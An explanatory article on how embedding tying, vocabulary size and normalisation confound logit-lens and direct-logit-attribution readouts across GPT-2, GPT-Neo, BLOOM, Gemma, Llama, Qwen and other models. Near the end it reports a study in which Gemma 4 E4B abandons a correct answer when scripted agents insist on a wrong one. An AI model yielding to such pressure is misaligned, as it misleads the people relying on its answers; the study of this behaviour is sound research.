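# Vocabulary size and embedding tying as confounds for the logit lens and direct logit attribution

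## What are tied embeddings, the logit lens and direct logit attribution?

The logit lens and direct logit attribution are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings, like both methods because they take little compute. Each needs one run of the model and a matrix that the model already contains. The logit lens turns the model's intermediate state after any layer into a ranking of possible next words. Direct logit attribution splits the model's final prediction into contributions from each part of the model.

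The output matrix holds one vector for every word or word fragment that the model can produce. Models with tied embeddings also use this matrix to turn incoming text into vectors, while others learn a separate matrix for that. The number of entries also varies, from about 32,000 to more than 260,000. Because of these differences, two models can give different readouts for reasons that have little to do with how they compute.

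### From token to prediction

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E maps each token to a vector that the model can process. It has one row per token, and each row contains d numbers, where d is the model's width. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version has a width of 1,600, so W_E contains about 80 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters.

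The row for the current token starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. The models discussed here are all transformers, which means a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already at the position. Each component computes a vector of width d and adds it to the stream. No component overwrites anything, so the vector after the last layer, L, is a plain sum:

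h_L = e + Σ_c o_c

Here e is the embedding of the current token (GPT-2 also adds a position vector) and o_c is the output of component c. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the whole architecture in this form in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

Two steps remain. The first is the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

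LayerNorm(h) = (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) ⊙ γ + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, the usual choice in newer models, leaves out the mean subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Then the unembedding matrix W_U, with one column per token, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit:

z = norm(h_L) W_U

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

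### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that these last two steps also give sensible results when one applies them too early. The post that named the method, *interpreting GPT*, skips the rest of the network and decodes the residual stream straight from a middle layer:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(norm(h_l) W_U)

The post's main example is GPT-2 processing the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but reasonable. After "an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and then, in later layers, the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", the lens gives "million" partway through the layers, and the model's final output is a comma. The guesses tend to converge towards the final output over the layers, often well before the last one.

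Implementations of the logit lens differ in how they normalise the vector, which matters when comparing models. nostalgebraist's plots used the normalised vector without the learned gain and bias. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit that brings the lens to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, applies the model's final normalisation before the output matrix, which is now the standard definition.

Training requires only the last layer's vector to suit W_U, so vectors from earlier layers may not be readable through it. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, yet produce gibberish under the lens. A poor readout may therefore mean that the information is absent, or that the layer encodes it differently from the last layer. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer to deal with the second case.

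To put a number on how far a layer's readout is from the final prediction, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. With p for the model's final distribution and q for the lens's distribution, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log2(p_i / q_i)

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. Suppose the final distribution puts half its probability on each of two tokens. A lens that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, those two among them, is 1 bit away; one that spreads it over eight is 2 bits away. KL divergence looks like a distance and isn't one, since swapping p and q changes the answer. nostalgebraist first described GPT-2's predictions as "jumping" away from the input and then converging smoothly, and had to qualify that picture in an addendum after readers suggested measuring from the input as well.

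### Direct logit attribution

Because h_L is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, every component ought to have its own share of each logit. The normalisation gets in the way. Its divisor σ depends on the whole sum, so nobody can say how much of σ belongs to one attention head. The usual remedy is to run the model, record σ for that input, and then treat it as a constant. LayerNorm then becomes, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector, and the contribution of component c to the logit of token w is

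DLA_c(w) = [(o_c − mean(o_c)) / σ(h_L) ⊙ γ] · W_U[:, w]

where W_U[:, w] is the column for token w. For RMSNorm the mean disappears and the root mean square of h_L replaces σ. Summed over all components and the embedding, and with the constant from β added, the contributions give back the logit exactly.

In an invented example, a model gets the prompt "The capital of France is". The embedding contributes 1 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "London", one attention head contributes 7 and 6, and one MLP contributes 5 and 1. The logits total 13 and 8. The head contributes most to the "Paris" logit, but the MLP supplies 4 of the 5-point difference between the two logits, and the head only 1. The head raises the logits of capitals in general, and the MLP mainly raises that of the French one. Taking the difference also removes any contribution that raises all logits equally, which wouldn't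 affect the softmax output.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. If an early head writes something that a later MLP needs to produce "Paris", the method attributes the MLP's output to the MLP alone. To measure indirect effects, researchers have to intervene, for instance by replacing the head's output with its output on another prompt and rerunning the later layers.

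The direct contributions of the embedding and every component through layer l sum to the logit lens's score at layer l, apart from the constant from β and a difference in scale. The scales differ because the lens divides by the spread of h_l, while direct logit attribution divides by the spread of h_L. Because the two methods are so closely related, any effect of the choice of W_U on one also appears in some form in the other.

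### One matrix or two

In a tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so each token has a single vector. That vector starts the residual stream when the token is an input, and it is also the column of W_U that the model uses to score the token as a possible continuation. According to *onóna* (2026), during training "each row receives gradients from its input and output roles."

The two matrices are equal as stored but not quite equal in the computation, because the gain γ acts after the last layer and before W_U. A residual-stream vector is therefore effectively multiplied by a rescaled copy of the embedding matrix. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, increases the difference by default, since it multiplies the gain into the unembedding and centres the result. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), which used the library on GPT-2 and similar models, therefore tests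 the embedding and unembedding separately even though the models tie them.

Tying became popular with recurrent networks, which preceded transformers and process text one word at a time. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) tried it on a network with 1,500 units per layer and the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. Tying removed the second matrix, which had 15 million parameters (10,000 words by 1,500 units), and so shrank the model from 66 million parameters to 51 million. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), fell from 78.4 to 74.3 on the test text. It rose from 37.8 to 48.5 on the training text, which Press and Wolf took as a sign of less overfitting.

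Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, derived the same method from theory at about the same time. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a model for giving probability to words similar to the right one, as measured by the input embeddings. Under idealised assumptions (zero training loss, among others), this term forces the output matrix to span the same subspace as the input matrix. In a small experiment, the measured distance between the two subspaces fell from almost 1, the maximum, to about 0.06. Matrices that share a subspace need not be equal, because one can be the other times some square matrix A. Inan and colleagues assumed that the network would learn to apply A itself. The theory behind tying therefore allows a linear map between a network's internal layout and its token vectors.

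Tying restricts the weights a model can learn during training, but storing the shared matrix as two separate copies afterward has almost no effect. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that saving the output matrix of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a tied model, as a separate copy changed perplexity from 11.6477 to 11.6455.

The case for tying weakens as models grow, because the matrices make up a smaller share of the parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pythia, a suite of untied models from EleutherAI, the two matrices account for 73.4% of the parameters at the 70-million size and 9.2% at 2.8 billion, where tying would save less than 5%. The paper also cites evidence from 2020 that separate matrices improve scores on a multilingual benchmark, and argues from its own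 experiments that a shared matrix serves the output side at the expense of the input side. Pythia's developers wrote in *Pythia* (2023) that they left the matrices untied because earlier work suggested this makes interpretability research easier, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tying is what makes the logit lens work.

Google, by contrast, ties the embeddings in its Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) says this is "to reduce model size", and with a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens the reduction is large. According to the parameter counts in *Gemma 2* (2024), the embedding matrix holds 590 million of the smallest model's 2.6 billion parameters, and untying would add another 590 million. Google also ties the embeddings in the 27-billion-parameter model, where untying would add about 4%.

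### Which models tie

A model's family name doesn't reliably tell you whether its embeddings are tied. People often class GPT-2 and Gemma as tied and Llama and Qwen as untied, but this is wrong for the small models that interpretability researchers like to use. Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B models are tied, and Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, lists Llama 3.2 among the families that still tie their embeddings. Qwen3's 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models are tied, while those from 8B up are untied. OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has tied and untied versions with nearly the same name.

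| Model | Embeddings | Vocabulary (matrix rows) | Width d | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M to 1.5B | tied | 50,257 | 768 to 1,600 | LayerNorm |
| GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | tied | 50,257 | 768; 2,048; 2,560 | LayerNorm |
| OPT 6.7B | tied | 50,272 | 4,096 | LayerNorm |
| BLOOM 1.7B | tied | 250,880 | 2,048 | LayerNorm |
| Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | untied | 50,304 | 512 to 2,560 | LayerNorm |
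| OLMo 1B (February 2024) | tied | 50,304 | 2,048 | LayerNorm without gain or bias |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | untied | 50,304 | 2,048 | LayerNorm without gain or bias |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 32,000 | 4,096 | RMSNorm |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 128,256 | 4,096 | RMSNorm |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | tied | 128,256 | 2,048; 3,072 | RMSNorm |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | tied | 256,128 | 2,304; 3,584; 4,608 | RMSNorm |
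| Gemma 3 4B | tied | 262,208 | 2,560 | RMSNorm |
| Gemma 4 E4B | tied | 262,144 | 2,560 | RMSNorm |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | tied | 151,936 | 1,024; 2,048; 2,560 | RMSNorm |
| Qwen3 8B, 32B | untied | 151,936 | 4,096; 5,120 | RMSNorm |

The vocabulary column counts rows of the matrix, which can outnumber the real tokens because developers pad the matrix or reserve rows for later use. Published figures disagree for this reason. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* gives 256,000 rows for the released checkpoint of the first Gemma 2B, while Google's report gives 256,128. For Pythia, Lopardo and colleagues write 50,257, which is GPT-2's number, but the savings they calculate from the actual checkpoints fit 50,304. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* also lists the wrong width for GPT-Neo 2.7B. It gives 2,048, but Lopardo and colleagues compare the model's token vectors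 entry by entry with those of Pythia 2.8B, which is possible only if both models have a width of 2,560.

Gemma 4 is the newest generation in Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* documentation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the E4B model's embedder 670 million parameters, enough for only one matrix of 262,144 by 2,560. Facebook Research's documentation for its own implementation lists every Gemma 4 model as having tied embeddings and final logits softcapped by a scaled tanh, which keeps them between −30 and 30. The two smallest models also have a separate embedding table for each layer, so the tied matrix is no longer their only embedding of the current token.

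A confound is a second difference between two things being compared that could produce the effect a researcher attributes to the first. Suppose the logit lens gives readable guesses from the fifth layer of GPT-2 but only from the twentieth of Llama 2. Tying could be the reason, but so could the vocabulary, normalisation, training data or model size, because all of them differ between the two models. These properties also tend to occur together for practical reasons. Tying is more attractive with a large vocabulary and less attractive in a large model, and the LayerNorm models in the table are mostly the older ones. The two OLMo 1B models come closest to a clean comparison because they share the same vocabulary, width and normalisation, but even they were trained on different versions of their training data.

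## What does tying predict about the readout of early layers?

The earliest vector the logit lens can read is the raw embedding, before any layer has added to it. Tying predicts, from the definitions alone, that the lens should return the token the model has just read rather than a guess at the next one. GPT-2 fits this prediction, but GPT-Neo, which is also tied, does not, because nearly all of its token vectors point in the same direction.

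### Why a tied matrix returns the input token

Leave out the normalisation for now, and GPT-2's position vector too. The lens multiplies the embedding e_t of the current token t by W_U. In a tied model, column j of W_U is the embedding e_j, so the score of token j after token t is

s(t, j) = e_t · e_j = |e_t| |e_j| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The scores for all pairs fill a table, W_E W_U, with one row per input token and one column per output token. On the diagonal, where a token meets itself, the score is the squared length |e_t|². Another token j can beat that only if |e_j| cos θ is greater than |e_t|. When all the vectors have similar lengths this almost never happens, so the largest score in each row sits on the diagonal. After "New", the lens gives "New".

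This is an input echo, in which the top token repeats the input token "New". It is usually a poor prediction of what follows "New", because English rarely repeats a word immediately. It is easy to mistake for a success because the top token is a real word that is clearly related to the text.

Making some vectors longer than others could move the top score off the diagonal, but it couldn't turn the table into a good predictor. Since e_t · e_j equals e_j · e_t, the table is symmetric: "York" gets the same score after "New" as "New" gets after "York". The softmax leaves a little room, because it divides each row by its own total Z_t, so the two probabilities can differ. Still,

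Z_t p(j|t) = exp(e_t · e_j) = Z_j p(t|j)

and in a long text sampled from these probabilities, each token t appears with a frequency proportional to Z_t. The equation then means that "New York" and "York New" would turn up equally often. Giving each token a fixed bonus, for instance to make common words likelier everywhere, doesn't change this.

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, makes the same objection in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calling tying "wildly unprincipled". The word "The" often follows a full stop but is hardly ever followed by one.

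Untied models don't have this restriction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts from a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and then unembeds it. With separate matrices, a token has one vector as an input and another as an output, so the score of "York" after "New" is independent of the score of "New" after "York". At best, such a model approximates bigram log-likelihoods, the log-probability of each token given only the one before it. In deeper models, the product of the two matrices, W_E W_U, describes the direct path, by which the embedding reaches the output without going through any other component. Other components take over part of the bigram prediction in these models. According to Elhage and colleagues, the direct path often helps with pairs that general grammar doesn't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama". They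 point out that the unembedding should therefore not be the inverse of the embedding, despite its name.

Restoring the normalisation changes the derivation little. Dividing by σ rescales a whole row without changing the order of its tokens. The gain γ weights each term of the dot product but keeps it symmetric in the two tokens, and the bias β only adds a fixed amount to each output token's logit. LayerNorm's mean subtraction can make the table somewhat asymmetric if the gain varies between entries, but not as flexibly as a freely learned output matrix could.

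### GPT-2 echoes and GPT-Neo doesn't

Aryaman Arora reported in an Alignment Forum discussion that for GPT-2, this table, W_E W_U, is a near-perfect autoencoder (a function that reproduces its input), since the top token is the one that went in. nostalgebraist had already described the raw input in *interpreting GPT* as close to a distribution that gives the input token a probability of 1. The distribution can't be exactly that for every token, because the table's 50,257 rows come from vectors with at most 1,600 entries, too few to keep every token fully separate from the others.

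For GPT-Neo, an earlier model family from EleutherAI, the same calculation gives one token whatever the input: the token with the longest vector. Tying can't account for the difference, because both families are tied. (Nanda's glossary lists GPT-Neo as untied, which *Towards Interpreting Language Models* contradicts.)

Arora also measured the average cosine between pairs of token vectors, which was 0.225 in GPT-2 small and 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M. At these averages, a rival token's vector would have to be more than four times as long as the input token's to get a higher logit in GPT-2 small, but only about 4% longer in GPT-Neo 125M.

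Another participant in the discussion found out why GPT-Neo's vectors are so similar: they share a large constant offset. The vectors have an average length of 11.4, and the mean of all the vectors has a length of 11. Write each embedding as e_t = m + u_t, where m is the mean over the vocabulary and u_t is the part specific to the token. Then

e_t · e_j = m · m + m · u_t + m · u_j + u_t · u_j

The first two terms are the same for every output token j, so they don't affect which token gets the highest logit. The third depends only on the output token, so it raises the logits of the same tokens after every input. Only the last term depends on both tokens. From the lengths above, the specific part u_t has a length of about 3, so the last term adds about 9 to the input token's own logit. Another token can make up for that by extending only about 0.8 further than the input token along the direction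 of m, because the third term multiplies this difference by 11, the length of m.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to reproduce the effect. Let A = (10, 1, 0) and B = (10.5, 0, 1).

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Decodes as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 105 | B |
| B | 105 | 111.25 | B |
| A minus the mean | 0.5625 | −0.5625 | A |
| B minus the mean | −0.5625 | 0.5625 | B |

The last two rows subtract the mean, (10.25, 0.5, 0.5), from both the input and the output vectors. Subtracting it from the input is necessary to restore the echo. Subtracting it only from the output vectors lowers both scores for A by the same 103 points, to −2 and 2, so B still scores higher. The centring that TransformerLens applies to W_U can't restore the echo for the same reason.

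The example leaves out the normalisation, as does Arora's formula for the forum calculation. LayerNorm's mean subtraction doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the average of one vector's entries, not the average vector of the vocabulary. With a gain of 1 on every entry, both tokens still decode as B after LayerNorm. A different gain could change this. Under RMSNorm, for example, a gain below 0.2 on the first entry and 1 on the others would make A decode as A again. The forum result therefore describes GPT-Neo's matrix, and the full lens could give a different readout if the learned gain shrinks the entries that hold the offset.

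Subtracting the mean reduces the average cosine in GPT-Neo to 0.0024, though this subtraction would push the average towards zero for almost any set of vectors. The average absolute cosine is still 0.18, about six times what random vectors of this width would give, so the vectors keep considerable structure beyond the shared mean.

Shared offsets are common in language models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that traced them to rare and unused tokens, which push all the vectors away from the origin in one direction. It also cites a finding that subtracting their average leaves the vectors spread almost evenly across all directions.

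*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) looks for the cause in the training updates. At each position, training moves the output vector of the correct next token towards the final residual-stream vector h and moves every other token's vector the opposite way. Under plain gradient descent, these moves are (1 − p_t)h for the correct token t and −p_i h for each other token i, times the learning rate, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The moves sum to zero, so the mean output vector does not change. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each entry's update by the size of that entry's recent gradients, so the moves may not cancel.

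The analysis applies to any model with a standard output layer, tied or not, but the consequences for the lens differ. If every column of an untied W_U includes the same offset vector m, this adds h · m to every logit and leaves the softmax output unchanged. In a tied model, the offset is also part of every input embedding, where it produces the term that favours the same tokens every time. This does not explain why GPT-2 ended up with a much smaller offset than GPT-Neo.

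### The direction that raises a token's logit

In the two-token example, adding A's embedding to the residual stream raises the logit of A by 101 and that of B by 105, so it is a poor way to make A more likely. Adding roughly (0.05, 0.53, −0.50) works much better, because it raises A's logit by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. The first entry of this vector is close to zero, even though the first entry of A's embedding is by far its largest.

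Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, raise this as a general problem for tied models. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so no vector can raise one logit and leave all the others untouched. The closest approximation, in the least-squares sense, comes from the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix. For a tied model it is

v_t = e_t (W_Eᵀ W_E)⁻¹

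This equals e_t for every token only if W_Eᵀ W_E is the identity matrix, meaning the columns of W_E are perpendicular and have length 1. Ordinary tying doesn't ensure that. So even with a single stored vector per token, the vector that represents "Paris" as an input is generally not the one that most selectively raises the logit of "Paris".

Gu and colleagues' remedy, pseudo-inverse tying, builds both matrices from a shared table Z with orthonormal columns and an invertible matrix T. The input matrix is Z T⁻¹ and the output matrix is T Zᵀ. They compared this with ordinary tying by continuing to train existing models. The final training loss of IBM's Granite4-350M-Base was 2.760 with pseudo-inverse tying and 3.482 with ordinary tying; for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, it was 3.336 and 3.526. Results were mixed when models were trained from scratch.

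They also argue that the method gives the logit lens a cleaner decoder, but their experiments measure training, the alignment of the matrices and later fine-tuning, not lens readouts. For the raw embedding, the improvement would be a cleaner echo. Multiplying the two matrices gives

Z T⁻¹ T Zᵀ = Z Zᵀ

which is symmetric again, so the direct path still can't learn that "York" follows "New" and not the other way round.

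One of their measurements seems inconsistent with the method they describe. They extract one set of directions from the input matrix and another from the output matrix, and report that the two sets differ slightly in conventionally tied models (a cosine distance of 0.0165 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base). If the matrices are exact transposes, the two sets should be identical and the distance should be zero. Perhaps they measured matrices that were not exactly tied. The argument about the pseudo-inverse is algebraic and doesn't depend on this result.

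### What the first MLP does in GPT-2

For a tied model to predict the next token, some component has to change the embedding before it reaches W_U. Even a single linear map A would remove the symmetry, because (e_t A) · e_j doesn't have to equal (e_j A) · e_t. In GPT-2, the first MLP makes much of this change with a nonlinear function, which is more flexible than a linear map.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses GPT-2 small's attention heads using the first MLP's output for a token in place of the token's raw embedding. The paper calls this output the "effective embedding" and describes it as what the model uses to identify tokens after the first layer.

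The first MLP could suppress the echo by outweighing the raw embedding or cancelling it. Components can erase information by writing its negative into the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some neurons and heads do this.

nostalgebraist had noticed the switch from the outside. Each layer of a transformer adds to its input, which makes gradual change easy to learn, so *interpreting GPT* expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and a slow turn somewhere in between. Instead, the readout jumped away from the input after a single layer. The post considered whether the model might keep "plasma" in the form of "the kind of word that comes after plasma", but doubted it, partly because the early guesses were often strange words like "Garland".

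Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured the switch without using the output matrix. They collected the residual-stream vectors for 128,000 tokens after every layer. For each layer, they fitted one linear map back to the embeddings and another forward to the final vectors, then calculated the median angle by which each map rotates the space. In GPT-2 large, the angle between the embeddings and the final vectors is 70.5 degrees. After the first layer, the angle to the final vectors falls to 46.3 degrees, so that layer covers about a third of the rotation. The angle back to the embeddings rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees.

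Chang and Bergen then searched for the smallest set of weights that makes bigram predictions when the other weights are set to zero. They kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights in place throughout. About 10 million additional weights were enough in every model they tried, and the largest share was in the first MLP. The predictions of the best such subnetwork in GPT-2 large had a correlation of 0.986 with true bigram statistics, measured on the negative log-probability of each next token. A tied model can therefore learn asymmetric bigram statistics very well, even though its direct path can't represent them. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork and kept everything else, the model produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token.

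Pythia is untied, yet its first layer makes the same kind of rotation as GPT-2's, so tying may not be why GPT-2 learned to rewrite its embeddings. The best subnetwork of Pythia 1B has a correlation of 0.987, almost the same as GPT-2 large's, and its weights are also concentrated in the first MLP. Subnetworks were concentrated there even before training, when the model's weights were random, and Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in the early layers may be responsible. Tied models do need the rewriting more, since their direct path can't represent bigrams.

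In GPT-2's later layers, the input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens. *interpreting GPT* found that the first "plasma" in a sentence that later repeats the word stayed especially visible, and guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them. It also gave a counterexample from the GPT-3 abstract, where "G" and "PT" faded at their first appearance although they too are unusual. How quickly the input token fades also depends on the model, and researchers have seen it persist past the first layer in BLOOM and OPT, both of which have tied embeddings.

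## Does tying explain which models the logit lens can read?

The logit lens is often said to work on GPT-2 because GPT-2 has tied embeddings. Foundation Model Engineering's online textbook chapter *Logit Lens & Attention Visualization* makes the usual argument that tying keeps GPT-2's middle layers aligned with its output, while an untied network "freely rotates and shifts the basis" from layer to layer. The chapter names BLOOM and Pythia as models on which the lens produces garbage.

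However, the lens works poorly on BLOOM and at least one other tied model, and it gives sensible results on several untied families, including Llama 2. Tying is therefore a poor guide to which models the lens can read, although it helps predict one way the lens fails.

### The argument for tying

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in a middle layer as it does at the output.

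A tied model uses the same vector for each token as an input and as an output. Because it starts and finishes in the same coordinate system, it seems to have little need to leave that system in between, so the logit lens should work at every layer. An untied model learns its input and output coordinates separately, so its layers have to convert from one to the other.

The weak point is that changing coordinates requires large layer outputs in any transformer. The residual stream carries h forward whatever a layer does, so to turn h into a rotated version hR, the layer has to output the difference, h(R − I). For a 90-degree rotation, that output is 1.4 times as long as h. The same pressure against large rotations therefore applies to untied and tied models. Training can also fit an untied W_U to whatever coordinates the middle layers already use, whereas a tied W_U has to serve as the input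 embedding table too. In principle, untied models could even be easier to read.

A tied model's residual stream also can't stay where it started, because the model has to predict the next token instead of repeating the current one. The large rotation that Chang and Bergen measured in GPT-2 may partly reflect this shift from the current token to the next, rather than a change of coordinates, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tying holds the stream in place.

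### Tied models that the lens can and can't read

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known failures of the logit lens, which it tests on several model families before proposing a replacement. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for a passage from a well-known machine learning abstract, even though the example used a version of the lens that nostalgebraist had extended for GPT-Neo. The extended version runs the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before decoding it.

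In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens fails in a different way, often returning the input token as the top token in more than half of the layers. Tying should produce this echo at the raw embedding, but here it lasts well into both networks. In BLOOM, the lens also gives the input token very high probability at many layers and positions.

BLOOM's parameter count shows that its embeddings are tied, although the textbook chapter treats them as untied. BLOOM 560M has a width of 1,024, so one matrix with 250,880 rows has 257 million parameters. Two would have 514 million, leaving about 46 million for the model's 24 layers, which need about 300 million.

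Even GPT-2's early readouts look better than they are, because the plain logit lens adds a fixed score for each token, whatever the input. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that subtracting this score worsened the target token's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. The score correlates with the log of the token's frequency (r = 0.656), so a good part of the early success comes from favouring common words. GPT-2 has no separate output bias, so the score presumably comes from β, the bias in the final LayerNorm, multiplied by W_U. Models with RMSNorm have no β, which could make their early layers look worse than GPT-2's for a reason unrelated to tying.

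A newer test uses Google's Gemma models. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave models short prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and counted how often the lens's top token was the correct answer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, the top token was never correct before layer 16 for any of the five kinds of prompt. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. On arithmetic it was 0.4% at layer 20, 26% at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23, close to the model's own accuracy of 66%.

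An early layer can score zero whether the lens echoes the last input token or outputs noise, because both count as wrong. After "Paris is the capital of", for example, an echo would be "of". Those layers may still contain the answer. Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the vector before decoding, and at layer 5 it reached 91% accuracy on sequences such as weekdays. But at its best layer the network got 100% of the geography prompts right, while Gemma itself gets 60%. The network must have learned some of the answers from its own training prompts, so its score overstates what the layer contains.

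Larger and newer Gemma models also become readable late. The GitHub repository *JLence* tests a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. "Paris" stays thousands of places or more from the top of the logit lens's ranking until about layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. This is one person's test of one prompt, but the depths agree with Billa's.

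A larger study of Gemma 4 E4B, Ni and Zou's *Silent Dissent* (2026), looked for facts that a model needs but that never appear in the text, such as Spain in a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Ni and Zou read layers 32 and 34 to 40 of 42. When the model answered alone and correctly, the logit lens had the unstated fact among its top 100 tokens 78 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. When scripted agents insisted on a wrong answer and Gemma gave in, the difference fell to 5 points, though the Jacobian lens, a later refinement of the logit lens, still showed a difference of 24 points. The model, the layers and the matrix were the same in both cases, so how readable a layer is depends on the prompt as well as the model.

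### Untied models that the lens can read

Llama 2 is untied and produced one of the best-known logit-lens results. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with one obvious continuation, such as a list of French words with their Chinese translations that ends just before the Chinese for "fleur". In the first half of the layers, the logit lens gave neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last five. The pattern held at all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

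Readouts like these would be very unlikely if Llama 2's coordinates were freely rotated, because a random rotation wouldn't turn the concept of a flower into the word "flower". The early layers are unreadable. The lens's distribution there has an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 or so bits of a uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. In BLOOM's early layers, by contrast, the lens assigns high probability to the input token.

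Later studies extended the result to other untied models. Billa repeated the experiment on the untied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and found the same pattern as in the tied Gemma 2 2B. In all four models, the top token was never correct in the first 70 to 80% of layers, and then accuracy rose sharply. Peak accuracy on arithmetic was 69% for Gemma, 70% for Mistral, 94% for Qwen and 99.5% for Llama. Gemma had the lowest peak on three of the five kinds of prompt.

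It is also by far the smallest of the four models, so it may have learned fewer of the answers. But size doesn't fully explain the difference. Shravan lists OLMo 2 as untied, and in Billa's test with prompts whose answer is London, OLMo 2 1B reached 60% at layer 13 of 16, while Gemma 2 2B was at 20% at layer 22 of 26, the layer Billa recommended for it.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. They found many English equivalents in both Gemma 2 27B, which is tied, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is untied. Gemma had the highest rate of the four models they tested. They attribute this partly to its mostly English training data. In their Llama example, the tokens become more interpretable from the middle layers on.

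*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each model read short stories about family relationships that end with a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and had to supply the relation. In every model, the lens gave the 14 possible family words a very high combined probability at a layer around two thirds of the way through. Predicting some family word is easier than predicting the right one, which most of the smaller models did poorly.

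The exact depth differed between families, with Phi-4 the earliest and Qwen2.5 the latest, but was consistent within each family. Some of these families include both tied and untied models. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are tied and Llama 3.1 8B isn't, while Qwen2.5 is tied up to 3B and untied at 7B. If tying controlled when a model becomes readable, the depth should differ between the tied and untied models in these families, though the untied models are also larger, which could in principle hide a difference.

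*JLence* has a small example of the same thing. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, and in both models the logit lens output for the Eiffel Tower prompt stops being noise at about layer 22. "Paris" does rank higher in the middle layers of the tied 1.5B model, between 173rd and 7,962nd, compared with 50,000th to 120,000th in the 7B model. But Gemma 2 2B is also tied, and "Paris" ranks between about 5,000th and 192,000th in its middle layers, so tying doesn't reliably give this advantage.

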